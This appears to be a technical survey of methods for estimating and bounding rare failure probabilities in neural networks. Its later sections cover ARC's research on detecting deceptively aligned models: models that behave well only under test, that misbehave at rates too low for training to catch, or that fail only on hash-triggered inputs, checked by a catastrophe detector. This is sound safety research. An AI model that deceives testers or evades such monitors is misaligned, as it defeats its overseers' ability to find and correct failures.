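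Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, used the weights to find the most probable failures. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. To keep the formulas short, let the Gaussian have mean zero and variance one in every direction. The most probable failing input is then the one closest to zero. Call it a, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved so that its centre is at a. The weight of a draw x is

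D(x)/Q(x) = e^(−|a|²/2) × e^(−a·(x−a)).

Now picture the plane that passes through a at right angles to the line from zero to a. For any x on the far side of this plane, a·(x−a) is positive, so the second factor is below 1 and the weight is at most e^(−|a|²/2). If all the failures lie on the far side, no single draw can upset the estimate. A failure on the near side can have an enormous weight, so it needs a centre of its own. Bai and colleagues find all the centres they need, which they call dominating points, as follows:

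1. Find the most probable failing input.
2. Remove everything on the far side of its plane from the search.
3. Find the most probable failing input in what is left, and repeat until no failing input remains.
4. Draw samples from an equal mixture of Gaussians, one centred at each point found, and weight them in the usual way.

Steps 1 and 3 use mixed integer programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. The network is linear once these variables are fixed, and a solver can search the combinations and prove that it has found the best one. Bai and colleagues proved that as the failure threshold rises, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows only polynomially, while 1/p grows exponentially.

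Their most realistic test used data from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten measurements per event. A network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons learned to tell signals from background with 87% accuracy. They took an event that the network classified correctly, added Gaussian noise with variances from 0.03 to 0.1, and estimated how often the answer changed. The search found 217 dominating points, and 50,000 samples were enough for tight confidence intervals at every noise level.

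That is a lot of points for a tiny network, and larger networks may have far more. The search also can't stop until the solver has proved that no failing input is left. This is the formal verification problem, so the same limits on network size apply. For networks small enough to solve, though, the method can't miss a separate cluster of failures.

In the same analysis, Bai and colleagues show that as failures get rarer, the ratio of −log p to |a|²/2 approaches 1, where |a| is the distance from the mean to the nearest failure. The estimate e^(−|a|²/2) therefore gives only the rough order of magnitude of p. If the failures fill everything beyond a plane six standard deviations from the mean, the estimate is e^(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the true probability is about 10⁻⁹.

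### Driving in simulation

Whether a self-driving car has an accident depends on its sensors, its software and what other drivers do. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues therefore tested the whole system in a simulator. Their scenario had six vehicles on about 2 km of a Californian highway. The random inputs were the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights of a neural network that drove the other five cars. That network had learned to imitate human drivers from public traffic recordings. The score was the shortest time to collision at any moment of the run, and a run counted as dangerous if its score fell below a threshold.

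They chose Q by the cross-entropy method, which adjusts a distribution step by step until it produces dangerous runs often:

1. Draw a few thousand runs from the current distribution, beginning with D.
2. Select the most dangerous 1%.
3. Change the distribution's parameters to make runs like these more probable, weighting each run to correct for the distribution it came from.
4. Repeat, then fix the distribution and draw fresh runs from it for the estimate.

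The cross-entropy method raises the level gradually, as adaptive multi-level splitting does. But it records its progress in the parameters of a distribution, so it can represent only failure patterns that the chosen family of distributions can describe.

The first test was on a car that steered mainly by lidar, a laser scanner. At the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the distribution learned by the cross-entropy method gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The same number of naive Monte Carlo runs also gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 1.3 million naive runs gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. For the same number of runs, the learned distribution reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5, but this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs needed to learn it. Using all 600,000 runs for naive Monte Carlo would have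 given a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

The method did better on a car that steered from camera images. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and another 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. By comparison, 50,000 naive runs gave an estimate of 11.3 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The method keeps its advantage when the learning runs are counted.

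The cross-entropy estimates for this car were lower than the naive ones at all four thresholds that O'Kelly and colleagues report. The clearest difference was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about two and a half standard errors. The differences may be due to chance, especially as the four estimates share the same runs, but a sampler that rarely generates some types of dangerous run would produce the same pattern. O'Kelly and colleagues also found that the starting conditions varied only half as much under the learned distribution as under D, because the learned distribution concentrated on situations such as other cars boxing in the test car.

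All of these figures also depend on the traffic model. The recordings show how people drive around other people, and drivers may behave differently around an automated car. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that p is meaningful only to the extent that the model of normal traffic is right, but say the dangerous scenarios found in testing are useful to engineers even if it is wrong. Researchers call this kind of testing *accelerated evaluation*, and they continued to work on it. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applied importance sampling with deep networks to it.

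### A confident underestimate

A sampler centred on one dominating point can miss the others, which leads to the under-coverage that Yang and colleagues still warned about in 2026. For example, suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if x is above 6 or below −5.5. The upper region has probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and the lower one 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the failure probability p is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸.

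Suppose a tester knows only about the upper region and recentres the bell curve at 6. About half the draws then fail. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ with a calculated error of less than 3%, but it is twenty times too low. The chance that a draw lands below −5.5 is less than 10⁻³⁰, and if one did, its weight would be more than 10²².

Arief, Bai and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). As failures get rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of the region that the sampler covers, and the calculated error stays small. More draws don't help unless their number grows exponentially.

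They also showed this with standard methods. In a two-dimensional example with two dominating points, they estimated probabilities as small as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, using 30,000 samples. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians did well, but a tester who doesn't know how many regions there are has no obvious reason to choose two.

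Their remedy is to give up on estimating p itself and to estimate an upper bound that is valid even if the sampler has missed something. It requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. In its simplest form, all the inputs are positive numbers, and if an input fails, so does any other input that is at least as large in every coordinate. A car that hits the vehicle in front when it brakes hard should, for example, also hit it when it brakes harder. It follows that if an input is safe, the whole box between it and zero is safe too. The procedure is then:

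1. Collect some inputs by any method, and run the system to see which of them fail.
2. Draw the box for every safe input. Everything outside the boxes counts as a possible failure, so no real failure is left out.
3. Train a ReLU network to separate failures from safe inputs, and make it more cautious until every input it classifies as safe lies inside a box.
4. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing, and estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling.

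Because this region contains every real failure, its probability is at least p. If the network in step 3 is poor, the bound is loose but still correct. Arief and colleagues could have skipped step 3 and used the boxes directly, but the boxes have a jagged boundary with many corners. In one case this gave 64 dominating points instead of 2 and made the bounds up to a hundred times looser.

In the two-dimensional example, the bounds always contained the true value, even though the inputs in step 1 came from the single-Gaussian sampler that had missed a region. However, the certificate depends on the assumption of monotonicity. A tester can refute this assumption by finding a safe input that is larger in every coordinate than a failing one, but no number of samples can confirm it. The assumption seems unlikely to hold for pixels, because making every pixel brighter does not generally make a misclassification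 more likely.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Cross-entropy and splitting methods need a score that shows how close a run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) considered agents for which the tester learns only whether a run failed. One was a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even a test as long as the training would yield only about three falls to learn from.

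Their solution was to use failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse and fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability f(x) that the agent fails from a starting position x. The stage of training was another input, so the network could make predictions for the finished agent. Running this predictor is cheap compared with running the agent, and the estimator uses it to decide which positions are worth testing:

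1. Draw x from D and accept it with probability √f(x). If it is rejected, draw again.
2. Run the agent from x, and if it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. Divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f over many fresh draws from D.

The square root is needed because the outcome is partly random even when x is fixed. A position with a predicted failure rate of 1% gets ten times as many tests as an equally common one with a predicted rate of 0.01%, and Uesato and colleagues proved that this gives the lowest variance if the predictions are right. If all the predictions are too high by the same factor, the factor cancels and the estimate is unaffected, so the predictor only needs to get the ratios between failure rates right.

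Uesato and colleagues' estimator needed 15,000 episodes of the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, while naive Monte Carlo needed 510,000. For an agent in a car-racing simulator, it needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for naive Monte Carlo. Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates because these failures were common enough to count. They ran 20 million naive episodes of the humanoid, but this kind of check would be infeasible for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

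Finding a single failure was much easier than estimating how common failures are, because a search can stop at the first weakness it finds, while an estimate has to account for all of them. For the median of five humanoid agents, testing guided by the predictor found a fall after 33 episodes on average, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

The estimates were also good enough to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during naive testing, so the tester could not tell them apart. With the predictor, the tester could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by naive testing.

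This method assumes that the finished agent fails in mostly the same situations as its predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a very low probability, and the estimator will then almost never test it. Uesato and colleagues note that this is less likely because a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor gave higher risks to positions unlike any it had seen. They also suggest running naive Monte Carlo as well and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This would expose a common failure that the predictor had missed, but not a rare one.

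### Asking only whether p is below a threshold

A regulator may not need the value of p if the only question is whether it exceeds some limit θ. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called PROVERO that answers this question by drawing independent samples from D. The user also chooses a margin η and an error rate δ. The guarantee has two parts:

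- If p is at most θ, the tool returns Yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If p is above θ + η, it returns No with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is possible. The guarantee holds for any network, so a missed region or a badly trained predictor can't invalidate it. But it covers only the chosen distribution, and any number of inputs can fail despite a Yes, as long as their total probability is small.

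PROVERO saves samples by trying easy questions first. To tell whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂, it needs

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples, which is a small number if θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart. It therefore begins with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until one of the tests settles the matter. In an example that Baluta and colleagues give, the threshold is 0.1, the margin is 0.001 and δ is 1%. Estimating p directly to that precision would take over 55 million samples. If p is really 0.3, PROVERO can return No after 4,246.

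PROVERO has no such advantage when p is close to a very low threshold. If the margin equals the threshold θ and δ is 1%, the final test takes about 64/θ samples, which is 64,000 for a threshold of 10⁻³ and 64 billion for 10⁻⁹. The full procedure needs somewhat more because it divides δ among its tests. The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/θ, as it does for naive Monte Carlo, because PROVERO is naive Monte Carlo with a better stopping rule. A tester who has seen no failures and only wants an upper bound needs fewer samples with simple counting. About 2,300 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that p is below 0.002. A Yes from PROVERO establishes no more than this when the threshold and margin are both 0.001.

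Baluta and colleagues used these settings to test 38 image classifiers, five of which had 15 to 50 million hidden units and were far too large for the formal solvers of the time. For each picture, they looked for the largest amount of noise at which PROVERO still returned Yes, and compared it with the smallest change that a deliberate attack needed to fool the network. On one convolutional network for handwritten digits, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.96 across pictures when the attack was projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradients towards an error. On another network the correlation was 0.69, and with a different attack it fell to 0.39.

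They suggest using the noise level as a stand-in for attacks when comparing networks, but warn that it is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Images that withstand more random noise tend to withstand stronger attacks too, but this correlation does not show how much smaller than the noise a successful attack can be.

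## What a failure probability says about the worst case

The correlations that Baluta and colleagues found don't show what a failure probability of, say, 10⁻⁹ implies about the worst input. Whether a set contains any failure is a different question from how much probability its failures carry, and the two are only loosely connected by logic. If the failure probability p is above zero, at least one failure exists.

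Beyond that, you can't work out either answer from the other. Failures can exist and have any probability, even zero. You also can't tell from a p of 10⁻⁹ how far the failures are from ordinary inputs, or how hard they are to find.

A bound on the failure probability p can rule out failures entirely if the input distribution D gives every input in the set a probability of at least m. A single failing input would then make p at least m, so proving that p is below m also proves that no input in the set fails. But m is usually tiny. If D picks ten tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, m is about 10⁻⁴⁷, and a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰ would still mean that about 10¹⁷ prompts fail.

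Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists two other worst-case questions: how far an input can move before any failure becomes possible, and which allowed input produces the highest loss. Geometry gives a partial answer to the first.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a case in which the probability determines the distance exactly. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose that the network's errors are all the pictures beyond a flat boundary, at distance d from the clean picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many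 pixels there are. The error rate is therefore

p = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A 224×224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy pictures, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy picture. Reducing the error rate to 10⁻⁹ increases this distance only to 0.60, and reducing it to 10⁻²⁰ increases it to 0.93. A change of length 0.60, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

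This relationship depends on the boundary being flat. The length of the noise hardly varies in so many dimensions, and about 1% of noisy pictures are more than 38.96 away from the clean one. If exactly those pictures were errors, the error rate would still be 1%, but the nearest error would be 38.96 away instead of 0.23. A tiny ball of errors only 0.01 away would add almost nothing to p.

To test whether real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat, Ford and colleagues examined several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The network that deviated most had been adversarially trained, and its nearest errors were further away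 than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, because training had made it more robust to small changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

In one example, a network misclassified a photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for a "poodle" error found one at 0.189. But a search for any error found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The searches can miss closer errors, so the distances they return are upper limits. The main comparison used an error rate of 1%, so it doesn't show whether the flat-boundary formula still works at 10⁻⁹.

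The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to the noisy pictures instead of the clean one. If the error rate in noise is p, and p is below one half, at least half of all noisy pictures are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. At p = 10⁻⁹ and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.60 of an error, whatever the network.

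### Randomized smoothing

A probability can yield a worst-case guarantee if the tester is allowed to change the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. Given a picture x, g returns the class that f most often gives to copies of x with Gaussian noise added.

Suppose there are two classes, and f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability p_A. An attacker shifts x by some change δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues ask how far the probability of A can fall. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its errors on the side towards which the cloud moves. For that f, the probability of A after the shift is

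Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ).

This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No other f with the same p_A does worse, so within that distance g's answer can't change. With more than two classes, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_B is the probability of the second most common class. If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, with the remaining 1% all in one class, R is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f.

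Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate has to rely on sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many it assigns to A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

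The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get class A, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million samples, and 6σ would take about seven billion.

The estimators in the previous sections could, in principle, raise this cap. If a tester could show that f's error rate in noise was below 10⁻⁹, the radius would be 6σ. Cohen and colleagues considered the method of Webb and colleagues but did not use it, because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Such guarantees matter because a certificate based on an estimate that had missed most of the failures would be false. The gain would also be modest, since an error bound 70,000 times smaller than the one from 100,000 clean samples makes the radius less than 60% larger.

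On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and was provably correct on 49% of test pictures for every change of length up to 0.5. For changes up to 3.0, the best result was 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. These certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier g, so the original network f may still fail on a picture right next to x. Gaussian noise certifies only round regions, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on regions of other shapes.

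### When the input distribution changes

Distribution shift lies between random noise and a deliberate attack, and a simple bound covers part of it. Let D be the distribution used for testing and D′ the one in deployment, and suppose that no input is more than r times as probable under D′ as under D. The failure probability in deployment is then

p′ = sum of D′(x) over failing inputs ≤ sum of r·D(x) over failing inputs = r·p.

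With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 1,000, for example, p′ is at most 10⁻⁶. For the bound to keep p′ below 10⁻³ under shifts with r up to a million, p must be below 10⁻⁹. This helps to explain why Wu and Hilton want estimates of such tiny probabilities.

The ratio r can be small when only the mix of inputs changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on systems that may decline to answer, gives an example from CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation and 18.18% of the official test data. If nothing else differed, r would be 18.18/6.25, or about 2.9, and no failure probability could more than triple. But the ratios for independent changes multiply, so if twenty independent features of an input can each become twice as common, r is 2²⁰, or about a million.

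The bound is uninformative against an attacker who picks one failing input x*. D′ then gives x* a probability of 1, so r is 1/D(x*). Since x* fails, p is at least D(x*), so r·p is at least 1 and the bound does not rule out a failure probability of 100%, however small p is. If D is continuous, r is infinite.

An infinite r doesn't require an attacker. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) has an example where training data take n values with equal probability and test data take the same n values plus one more. For large n, the two distributions are almost identical, but the ratio for the extra value is infinite. The remedy is to treat such inputs separately. For any cut-off t,

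p′ ≤ t·p + (the probability under D′ of inputs that became more than t times as likely).

Suppose that p is 10⁻⁹ and that all but one in 10,000 deployment inputs are at most 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing. Then p′ is at most 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻⁴ for the remaining inputs makes up nearly all of this bound, so a smaller p would hardly improve it. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves a related limit for systems that choose which inputs to answer. If inputs that testing never covered are likely enough in deployment, any valid procedure must almost always refuse to issue a certificate, no matter how many samples it has.

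For Gaussian noise, r is infinite, but a useful bound still exists. By the argument behind randomized smoothing, if failures have probability p in noise around x, they have probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + |δ|/σ) in the same noise around x + δ. For p = 10⁻⁹ and a shift of 3σ, the bound is about 0.14%, which is more than a million times p but still far below 1.

All these bounds assume that the same inputs count as failures before and after the shift. *Available Guardrails* warns that when the right answers change but the inputs do not, density ratios contain no information about the problem. For example, a model that gives correct legal advice until the law changes can go from a low failure rate to a high one even though r = 1.

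### Which quantity to measure

Worst-case testing matters when someone is trying to cause a failure, because a low p offers little protection against an attacker who can use gradients instead of searching randomly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, includes an image classifier with ordinary training that kept its correct answers on 97.64% of small random perturbations, but a gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

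In defense of probabilistic robustness, Mangal and colleagues argued in 2019 that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks, because real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security, and failure probabilities with safety and reliability. Engineers already state reliability as a number, such as the probability that an emergency shutdown system fails when needed, and safety standards set limits on such numbers.

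Worst-case training also costs accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a compromise in which the network has to be right on most perturbations of a picture instead of all of them. The user sets a tolerance ρ, and a picture counts as a failure only if the network misclassifies more than a share ρ of its perturbations. Training works as follows:

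1. Draw random perturbations of each training picture and compute the network's loss on each.
2. Find the threshold that only a share ρ of the losses exceed.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the losses above the threshold, and ignore the others.

They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10, letting each pixel value change by up to 8/255. The figures are percentages of test pictures:

| Training | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under attack |
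|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The compromise keeps nearly all of the accuracy and does best on random perturbations, but it gives no protection against the attack.

The theory in the same paper helps to explain this. Robey and colleagues study two classes of data that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with perturbations of length up to ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while at ρ = 0 it does not shrink. They present this as avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the loss shrinks because robustness to almost all perturbations is a much weaker requirement than worst-case robustness. Their formulas show that the best classifier for tolerance ρ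 is the best worst-case classifier for a much smaller maximum perturbation. With 150,528 dimensions and ε = 1, that maximum is about 0.006 at ρ = 1% and about 0.015 even at ρ = 10⁻⁹.

Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training. In their benchmark, adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. On CIFAR-10, 98.01% of pictures passed the 99% test after standard adversarial training, compared with 92.56% for the method of Robey and colleagues and 89.82% for ordinary training.

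Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Zhang and colleagues count only pictures that the network classifies correctly to begin with, and say that Robey and colleagues were wrong to include the others, since a stable wrong answer is not robustness. But Robey and colleagues' formula requires the correct label, so it counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' percentages by each network's clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures that pass. This share is about 82% for adversarial training, 83% for Robey and colleagues' method, 85% for ordinary training and 89% for training on random uniform noise. For noise about three times as large, adversarial training does better than training on noise by this count too, with an average accuracy of about 81% compared with 78%. Adversarial training therefore improves probabilistic robustness,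 but it also lowers clean accuracy, and for small noise that loss outweighs the gain.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) move further towards the probabilistic goal by training on adversarial examples but giving slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept its answer on 80.62% of perturbations at the largest noise level, compared with 77.03% after standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80%. They call this loss of worst-case robustness nominal, which seems wrong for a drop of 13 percentage points when the gain was less than four.

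None of these training results concern very rare failures. The strictest tolerance in both Robey and colleagues' table and the benchmark is 1%, which naive Monte Carlo can measure easily. Certified bounds cover somewhat rarer failures. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies networks against random noise with 99.99% probability. Accepting that probability instead of a worst-case guarantee enlarges the certified region by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. Zhao's survey lists 15 papers on estimating or bounding probabilistic robustness, nearly all of them about image classifiers, and describes generative AI as an open problem.

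Some researchers want to estimate the failure probability so that they can improve the worst case. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the total probability of bad inputs and reducing it, as an alternative to adversarial training. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says adversarial training might fail in cases of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it seems to be under test. An estimator would help in those cases only if it could detect failures that no search had found.

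## 2022 to 2024: estimating a failure without finding one

Every sampler described so far has to find failures before it can estimate how common they are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies theoretical problems in AI safety, wanted an estimator that would work even when no search could find a failure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wanted an estimate of p that developers could use in training. If the estimate depends smoothly on a network's weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (ARC, 2024) points out that with importance sampling, lowering the estimate means finding inputs that fail and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. An estimator that needs no failing inputs would offer a different way to train.

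### Deceptive alignment and the wide distribution

A deceptively aligned model behaves well until it sees signs that nobody is testing it any more, and then behaves badly, like Hilton's imaginary model that waits for the year 2032. Mark Xu argued in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) that a good estimator could detect such a model. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally and behave badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens once in 10¹² tests. A billion tests would then have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the model. But a benign model would be far less likely to take a catastrophic action by accident, because such an action is complicated. If the benign model's probability of doing so were 10⁻⁴⁰, an estimator could be wrong by a factor of a million and still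 tell the two models apart.

Xu adds that a deceptive model might not need to recognise tests. Since deployment usually lasts longer than training, it could misbehave at a very low rate. If it misbehaved on one input in 10¹¹, it would have a 1% chance of doing so during a billion training inputs, but would do so about ten times in a trillion deployment inputs.

To detect deception that depends on the input, the tester needs a distribution on which the model sometimes misbehaves. Wu and Hilton's wide distribution, which covers every possible deployment input, is meant to provide this. However, most of its inputs may be very strange, and even a benign model can do strange things with them. If "catastrophe" included any command that deletes a file, a benign model might produce one by accident on a billionth of these inputs, which would hide a deceptive model's catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹². Wu and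 Hilton therefore require a very demanding definition of catastrophe. Xu reserves the word for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

### Hash functions

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. A computer can calculate the hash in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt is 256 zeros. Finding such a prompt by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or 10⁷⁷. Splitting would not help either, because changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole hash, so inputs close to one that almost works are no more likely to work than any others.

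The failure probability is nevertheless easy to estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) follow random bits through the steps of SHA-256 and assume that the inputs to each step are independent. Under that assumption, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is each output bit. If the output bits are also independent, the probability of 256 zeros is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

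This is a best guess and probably not the exact value. If the prompts are 256-bit strings, the true p is a whole number divided by 2²⁵⁶, and that whole number may be zero. Treating the strings as independent gives a probability of

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

that at least one of them works. So the estimate is reasonable even though nobody knows whether a failure exists. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that moved it by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

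The example shows that estimation can be easy where search is infeasible, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to look random, but training gives networks structure, so an estimate that assumes randomness can be badly wrong.

### The presumption of independence

The assumption behind the hash estimate is a general rule. If you know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as

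E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

and revise the estimate if you later notice a connection. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. Mathematicians already use it informally, for instance to guess how many primes come in pairs such as 11 and 13.

Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 0.23% of numbers. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lowers the estimate to 0.31%, about 30% above the figure that assumes independence. For x and x + 1, assuming independence also gives 0.23%, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the right answer is zero.

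Christiano and colleagues also give an example with a small logical circuit. A circuit with the same behaviour takes three random bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and computes:

- S, which is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- A, which is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- B, which is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- The output, which is 1 if A and B differ.

If we assume independence at every step, A and B each have probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the output has probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%. Trying all eight inputs gives the true probability, 25%.

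The estimate is wrong because A and B both depend on S. When S is 0, A, B and the output are all 0. When S is 1, A and B are each 1 with probability 3/4, and treating them as otherwise independent gives an output probability of 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4), or about 19%. This is closer but now too low, because A and B are also linked through z₁ and z₃. When S is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so one of A and B is 1 and the other equals z₂. They differ when z₂ is 0, which happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.

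Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. They propose it as an alternative to formal verification, which requires certainty, and to interpretability research, which usually aims to make a network understandable to people.

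"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) lists six properties that a good estimator should have, but no estimator known at the time had all six. Its own method, cumulant propagation, tracks a chosen set of correlations and sets the rest to zero, which can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z, and nobody has computed the correlation between X and Z. Setting it to zero makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible 0.42, but the paper leaves open how to make this sort of repair efficiently in general.

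Someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Proving that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the truth if B and C are both −1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

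### The engineering assistant

Xu applied these ideas to an imaginary AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector checks its suggestions during training. Xu assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, that a useful assistant could avoid triggering it, and that running it on every suggestion after training would take too many resources.

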